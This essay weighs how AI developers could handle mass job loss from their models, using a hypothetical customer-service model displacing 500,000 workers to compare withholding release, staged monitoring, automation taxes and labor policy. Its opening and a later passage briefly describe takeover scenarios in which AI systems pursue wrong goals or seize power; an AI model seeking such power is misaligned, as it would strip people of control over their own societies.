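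From there, Bales describes three routes to existential catastrophe. A few people or countries could gain lasting control, societies could hand most decisions to AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, or a disorganized society could fail to stop AI systems from seizing power. The earlier steps have some support, since research links inequality to unrest and the pandemic showed that one emergency can use up the capacity to handle others, but the three routes are speculative, as Bales notes.

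Risk frameworks also cover less extreme harms. Suppose a cyberattack on hospitals would normally kill 200 people, but kills 2,000 because a government facing mass unemployment and unrest responds too slowly. Job loss would have contributed to "severe harm" as OpenAI defines it, even without permanent damage to humanity. One harm can also prevent others, as in Bales's example of a dramatic AI accident that leads to careful regulation. Layoffs could have the same effect if angry voters demanded stricter rules for AI while their governments could still enforce them.

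## Choosing between release decisions, monitoring and labor policy

A developer that expects its model to put many people out of work has three broad options. It can treat the job losses as catastrophic harm and hold the model back until it has safeguards. It can release the model, track the losses separately, and slow down if they are worse than forecast. Or it can leave the problem to governments, which can tax automation, insure workers and write labor law.

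A hypothetical case can help test each option. A developer finishes a model that answers customer calls and messages, and its economists expect American employers to lay off 500,000 customer-service workers within three years because of it. Each worker earns $40,000 a year. The men in Davis and von Wachter's study lost 1.4 years of pay when unemployment was low and 2.8 years when it was high. At those rates, the workers would lose $28 billion to $56 billion in total. The total would reach $200 billion only if each worker lost ten years of pay.

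Scaling down the central estimate for office workers gives roughly 2,000 to 4,000 early deaths over twenty years, and probably fewer if most of the workers are young. The case falls well short of OpenAI's dollar threshold for severe harm, and it reaches "thousands" of deaths only if deaths spread over decades count.

### The case for blocking the release

Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, argue that AI safety research focuses too narrowly on harmful content, manipulation and existential threats. They think the greatest immediate risk may be to people's agency and dignity at work. As evidence, they cite a study which found that online job posts for writing and coding fell by 21 percent relative to posts for manual work after ChatGPT appeared. Job posts don't show how much income anyone lost, but they cover freelancers, whom layoff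 counts leave out.

Hazra and colleagues also describe a harm to people who keep their jobs. Households assume their earnings will be fairly steady when they borrow and save. Workers who can no longer predict their income tend to save more and spend less, so a customer-service worker might put off buying a house even if her employer never dismisses her. Event studies would miss this harm, because the workers they use for comparison may be just as worried.

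Hazra and colleagues use a distinction from the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh to answer the view that AI safety should deal only with catastrophes because the stakes are highest there. A decisive risk arrives in one event, such as an AI system seizing power, while an accumulative risk builds up as many smaller harms weaken a society until it can't recover. Job loss could contribute to an accumulative catastrophe, much as in the gradual disempowerment argument. But that argument concerns the automation of most work by many models over many years, so it is of little use to a developer deciding whether to hold back one model that replaces 500,000 people.

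Some writers on forums about AI risk rank mass job loss above sudden disasters because they think it is far more likely. They argue that a 50 percent chance of 50 million deaths from unemployment deserves as much attention as a 0.5 percent chance of 5 billion deaths from an AI takeover, since both amount to 25 million expected deaths. The 50 million figure is weak because it relies on older research linking each extra percentage point of unemployment to about 2 percent more deaths. Finkelstein and colleagues found that deaths fell in the places the Great Recession hit hardest. Displaced workers do die earlier, but at 12,000 to 18,000 extra deaths per million workers over twenty years, 50 million deaths would require 3 to 4 billion displaced workers, roughly everyone in the world who has a job.

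Hazra and colleagues want AI safety to give labor harm more attention, but they don't propose blocking releases over it. Although they see some logic in slowing AI progress, they doubt it would work, because development would move to other companies or countries. Their six recommendations include better unemployment insurance, retraining, open training data, watermarks on AI-generated content, and payments to people whose work developers use for training.

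Another objection to blocking releases is that it would draw attention away from sudden disasters. Frazier thinks the two concerns need not compete, since the experts and tools that monitor employment could help detect other AI risks. He may be right about monitoring, but the power to stop a release is harder to use for both. Most capable general-purpose models will replace some workers, so a category that included job loss at this scale might apply to nearly every major release. Companies would then either stop releasing models or, more likely, get used to granting themselves exceptions, and that habit could carry over to decisions about weapons.

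### What a safeguard against useful automation would be

The usual safeguards, refusing harmful requests and watching for suspicious accounts, do not prevent labor effects. A customer who asks how to return a faulty kettle should get the same answer whether or not a worker who used to answer such questions has been dismissed.

The developer could try to use its contracts to limit how employers use the model, for example by forbidding any company from replacing more than a tenth of its support staff in a year. But the developer sees only how many messages a company sends, not how many people it employs, and the company could say that its staff had left by choice. A state is better placed to enforce such limits. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) reports that Illinois banned the use of AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals in 2025, and that other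 states are considering similar bills.

Developers could also design products to help workers. The Hamilton Project's *Building pro-worker AI* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) defines pro-worker technologies as those that make human skills and expertise more valuable. A model that coached new customer-service workers through difficult calls might qualify. But once the model could handle those calls itself, employers would have little reason to keep paying the workers. Design can delay replacement while the model still needs help, but after that, replacement depends on employers' choices.

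The Indian framework *ASTRA* (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026) counts something as an AI safety risk only if a new version of the AI could conceivably reduce it. The framework leaves out labor disruption because technical changes alone cannot solve it, but still ranks it and other broad social harms among the most existential threats that AI poses.

OpenAI's framework excludes a slow harm if anyone can feasibly repair it, whereas *ASTRA* excludes a harm if the developer can't repair it. Both rules can exclude lost wages, because a government could replace them but a software update could not. Together, the rules would leave some large harms out of both frameworks, even though each rule looks cautious on its own.

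Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) count labor disruption as a safety risk in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*. They cite a forecast that India and Sub-Saharan Africa will supply about two-thirds of the world's new workers in the coming years, when AI may be closing off entry-level jobs. They also fear that automation will block the path by which poorer countries have developed.

The two frameworks probably disagree because they are written for different readers. Population growth can't explain the disagreement, since the same forecast covers India. *ASTRA* lists problems that people who build and audit particular systems can fix, starting with education and lending. The African paper proposes an agenda for governments, including an African AI safety institute and protection for people most vulnerable to AI's economic effects. Neither proposes holding back a model because of job losses.

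Withholding the customer-service model is the only safeguard that would reliably work, but it has two further problems. If a rival were six months behind, the workers would keep their jobs for six more months and then face nearly the same long-run loss. A private company would also be deciding that customer-service workers keep their jobs while, say, translators don't. Nobody elected the company to make that choice, or to put half a million people out of work by releasing the model. That is a good reason to warn the public early, so that elected officials can decide, rather than release the model without comment.

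### Tracking job loss separately

The main AI companies already study the economic effects of their products. Anthropic publishes an Economic Index, which uses data from its Claude models to show how people in different occupations use AI. In September 2026 the company published forecasts for the American economy to 2030. Open Magazine's *AI Could Boost US Economy but Squeeze Jobs and Wages, Anthropic Warns* reports that output rises in all three scenarios, but faster automation could leave knowledge workers with stagnant wages or without jobs.

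Anthropic has also committed $200 million to research into promising public policies and $150 million to a fellowship program for people early in their careers, according to its *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The research fund equals $400 for each worker in the test case, though its purpose is to find out which policies work, not to compensate anyone.

OpenAI's public commitments are vaguer. In *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact*, Huamani (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted the gains from AI to be "widely shared". Altman had also met Senator Bernie Sanders to discuss a public wealth fund that would own shares in AI companies. According to Brookings, an OpenAI white paper described such a fund without endorsing any specific proposal. In *Economic Policy for AGI*, Jacobs and Imas (2026) of Google DeepMind assess eleven policies by their feasibility, their effects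 on people's welfare and agency, and how well they would hold up in different economic futures.

Under the companies' published rules, none of this research can currently delay a model's release. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework proposes that governments should be able to block dangerous deployments, while its separate Economic Policy Framework covers jobs and recommends what the government should do as conditions worsen.

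In the economic framework, Anthropic (2026) sorts its recommendations by the unemployment rate. At about 5 percent, it proposes wage insurance, training grants and investment accounts for every American. At about 10 percent, it adds longer unemployment benefits and would support rules on the pace of displacement. If unemployment passed its historical peaks, the government would need new taxes and ways of sharing income, but Anthropic is not yet ready to recommend specific ones.

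Anthropic supports slowing job displacement only if the rules apply to every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose its market to the others. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* describes this as conditional support for slowing AI development. But Anthropic's framework refers to the rollout of AI and the pace of displacement, so the rules could apply to employers without delaying any new model.

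The test case would leave unemployment far below the 10 percent level. The American rate was 4.1 percent in September 2026, according to 赵 in *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来*, a report on a talk at Harvard. If all 500,000 workers were unemployed at once, the rate would rise to about 4.4 percent. Reaching 10 percent would take about 10 million more unemployed workers, as many as twenty such models would displace. Anthropic says governments should also watch wages, underemployment and labor's share of income, but the test case would barely change these national figures either.

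A trigger suited to this case would track the affected occupation and the people who leave it. Before the release, the developer would publish its forecast of 500,000 job losses and the assumptions behind it. It would then sell the model only to a group of employers that together have about a tenth of the country's customer-service jobs and that agree to share payroll records. At the forecast pace, those employers would dismiss about 8,000 people in the first six months.

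The developer would also commit in advance to a stopping rule. For instance, it might stop selling to new employers if fewer than half of the dismissed workers had found jobs within six months, or if those who had were earning over 20 percent less than before. These thresholds are only illustrative. A group of 8,000 people is large enough to measure the share who have found jobs to within about one percentage point. National statistics would not show the effect, because if 3 million Americans do this work, 8,000 is less than 0.3 percent of them.

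A limited release would probably make the harm look too small. The first 8,000 people dismissed could apply to call centers that had not yet adopted the model, but far fewer call centers would be hiring when the last 100,000 lost their jobs. The rule would have to apply again at each later stage. Following everyone dismissed in the first six months would also take at least a year, and their pay in that year would only weakly predict their pay ten years later.

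The forecast would be useful even if the developer never slowed down. A developer that has tested its model and watched how early customers use it can know months in advance that a certain kind of work is at risk. The government learns later, from payroll figures, and the workers may get no notice. This is the best argument against leaving labor harm out of risk frameworks, because a slow harm that nobody has to report is easy to miss until it is large.

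The developer has reasons to distort the forecast, though. A high number could attract regulators, but it could also appeal to employers who want to cut costs. To check the forecast, outside economists would need access to the data behind it. GovAI's *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* recommends frequent data collection on AI adoption and closer tracking of people who change jobs, which would help. Anthropic goes further, saying the government should require AI companies, including Anthropic, to report on how customers deploy their models and the effects on workers.

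OpenAI's Research Categories would be the easiest place for this work. But the developer in the test case still faces the rival problem if it delays later stages alone. A regulator could remove it by requiring the same stages of every developer whose model did the same work.

### Taxing or pricing automation

A tax could make employers take workers' losses into account without anyone deciding which jobs to protect. At the Harvard event, Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, compared a tax on tokens to taxes on carbon and tobacco and saw it as a way to discourage excessive adoption of AI.

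In the test case, suppose the software that replaces one worker costs $10,000 a year and the employer saves a net $30,000 a year. If the worker loses 1.7 years of pay, the average in Davis and von Wachter's study, her loss is $68,000. A tax of about $8,000 a year for ten years has the same present value at a 3 percent discount rate. The employer would still save $22,000 a year, so it would still dismiss her. If all 500,000 jobs disappeared, the tax would raise about $4 billion a year, enough to compensate the workers in full, but it would prevent few of the layoffs.

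A tax set at the value of the harm to a laid-off worker, $8,000 a year, would prevent only layoffs that save the employer less than that. Those layoffs are worth preventing because the worker loses more than the employer gains. The tax would still allow automation that saves more.

A tax on tokens is a crude way to do this. In the example, it would have to add 80 percent to the price of the software. The same rate would apply to a clinic that used the model to help its nurses and to a small shop that had never employed support staff. Unlike a ton of carbon, which does the same damage whoever burns it, a token may or may not displace a worker. The tax would also shrink as AI got cheaper. If the software's price fell to $2,000 a year, an 80 percent tax would raise only $1,600, but the worker's loss would be unchanged.

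Charging employers for each dismissal would be more precise but easier to avoid. Many people leave call centers every year, so an employer could shrink its staff without dismissing anyone by not replacing them. This would harm the people it would otherwise have hired, yet the employer would owe nothing. The charge might also make employers reluctant to hire. According to Brookings, New York lawmakers have introduced bills that would tax companies for replacing workers or withhold subsidies from them. Withholding subsidies is probably more workable, since a government can reasonably ask a company seeking public money to show its payroll records.

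Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson suggest taxing labor and capital more equally, which avoids the need to define automation. Companies currently have a tax reason to prefer software to staff, whether or not the software does the work better. Like the $8,000 tax, removing that advantage would affect close decisions most, and officials would not have to judge why a particular worker left.

Anthropic also proposes tax credits for companies that adopt AI but keep workers and move them into substantially different roles. It acknowledges that similar subsidies have preserved jobs during downturns but can prop up unproductive firms and attract fraud. A call center with no other work for its employees could not legitimately claim the credit.

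The companies' proposals would tax AI much later than the test case would require. Anthropic published a collection of policy ideas, not necessarily its own positions, that includes taxing automation once AI has reduced wages and jobs for large parts of the workforce. The Economic Policy Framework lists taxes on tokens, computing or AI revenue only as possible responses to unprecedented unemployment. Fortune (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would consider taxing "relevant companies" to pay for a universal basic income if demand for labor fell more permanently.

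Much of the case for slowing automation depends on governments failing to compensate the people it harms. Anthropic's framework cites a 2026 paper by Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz for the principle that policymakers should steer or stagger a disruptive technology when the tools for redistribution are imperfect. If the government collected the $4 billion a year and paid it to the dismissed workers, there would be much less reason to delay the model. A staged release is therefore easier to justify in a country without such a program.

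### Leaving it to labor policy

Someone who wants to keep job loss out of risk frameworks can still want a strong government response. Brookings sorts the responses into "brakes" on automation, "steers" for employers and workers, "buffers" against hardship, and "shifts" in how people earn and share income. The table gives an example of each, with its estimated effect on the 500,000 workers.

| Strategy | Example | Effect in the test case |
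|---|---|---|
| Brakes | Laws requiring human judgment in health insurance decisions | Protect a small share of the jobs, since most calls involve no such decision |
| Steers | Recruiting workers into nursing and skilled trades | Help people who can afford the time to train |
| Buffers | Wage insurance worth up to $10,000 a worker | Costs up to $5 billion and covers 9 to 18 percent of the losses |
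| Shifts | An investment account for every American | Comes too late, since $1,000 earning 5 percent a year grows to about $1,160 in three years |

Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts would not help people who lose their jobs soon, and says the government should start them early so they have time to grow. Wage insurance would help sooner, but workers would still bear most of the loss unless the government made the insurance much more generous than the earlier American program.

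Other proposals would expand help for displaced workers more directly. GovAI suggests exploring an adjustment program that could grow or shrink with the number of people AI displaces. The economist Robert Litan works out the details and cost of a new kind of insurance against AI job losses in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*. Frazier suggests a national service program, partly because AI might take over the new jobs that people retrain for.

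The main objection to acting now is that nobody knows how many jobs AI will eliminate. Economists can still plan for several possibilities at once. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) combine different assumptions about growth, inequality, job displacement and capital's share of income, then examine what each combination would mean for the federal debt and for policy. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about the speed and size of the losses is no excuse for failing to help workers now. That argument is persuasive for unemployment insurance, which helps people regardless of why they lost their jobs, but less so for a tax on automation, where a mistake could discourage useful technology.

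Programs that start after layoffs may also come too late to prevent a political backlash. Equitable Growth's paper on Trade Adjustment Assistance (2026) cites research suggesting that poor responses to economic disruption helped fuel right-wing populism in the United States and other rich countries.

The workers most at risk have little say in how employers use AI. Just under 6 percent of American private-sector workers belong to a union, and Brookings researchers found that people in the jobs most exposed to AI are the least likely to be members. Hazra and colleagues warn that large AI companies could shape the rules meant to restrain them, a problem known as regulatory capture. A developer that funds research on labor policy may do valuable work, but it has a financial interest in whether that research recommends a tax on developers.

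National labor policy also does little for workers in other countries. If the same model caused call centers abroad to close, the United States could tax the developer, but Congress would be unlikely to send the money to the dismissed workers. Anthropic notes that only 52 percent of the world's people have any form of social protection. A published forecast would at least give foreign governments some warning.

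### When several models arrive together

Holding back the customer-service model would do little lasting good, and a staged release with a public forecast would have far smaller downsides. The case for holding back would be stronger for a model, or a group of models, that threatened to displace many millions of workers within a few years. Anthropic accepts that retraining, job matching and relocation may fail if AI can replace human labor across most of the economy.

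At that scale, a limit based on unemployment would take effect too late. By the time the rate reached 10 percent, about 17 million people would be looking for jobs, roughly 10 million more than in September 2026, and many would face years of lower pay. If developers published forecasts before releasing their systems, a regulator could act earlier. For example, if developers together expected to displace 10 million people within three years, the regulator could spread out the releases, or require employers to stagger their layoffs, while those people still had jobs.

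The regulator could not just add up the forecasts, because two developers selling similar models might both predict the same 500,000 layoffs. It would have to ask each developer how many of those jobs would disappear if the other's model were already on sale. It would also need the authority to delay every comparable model at once, which neither a single developer nor the current American frameworks can provide.
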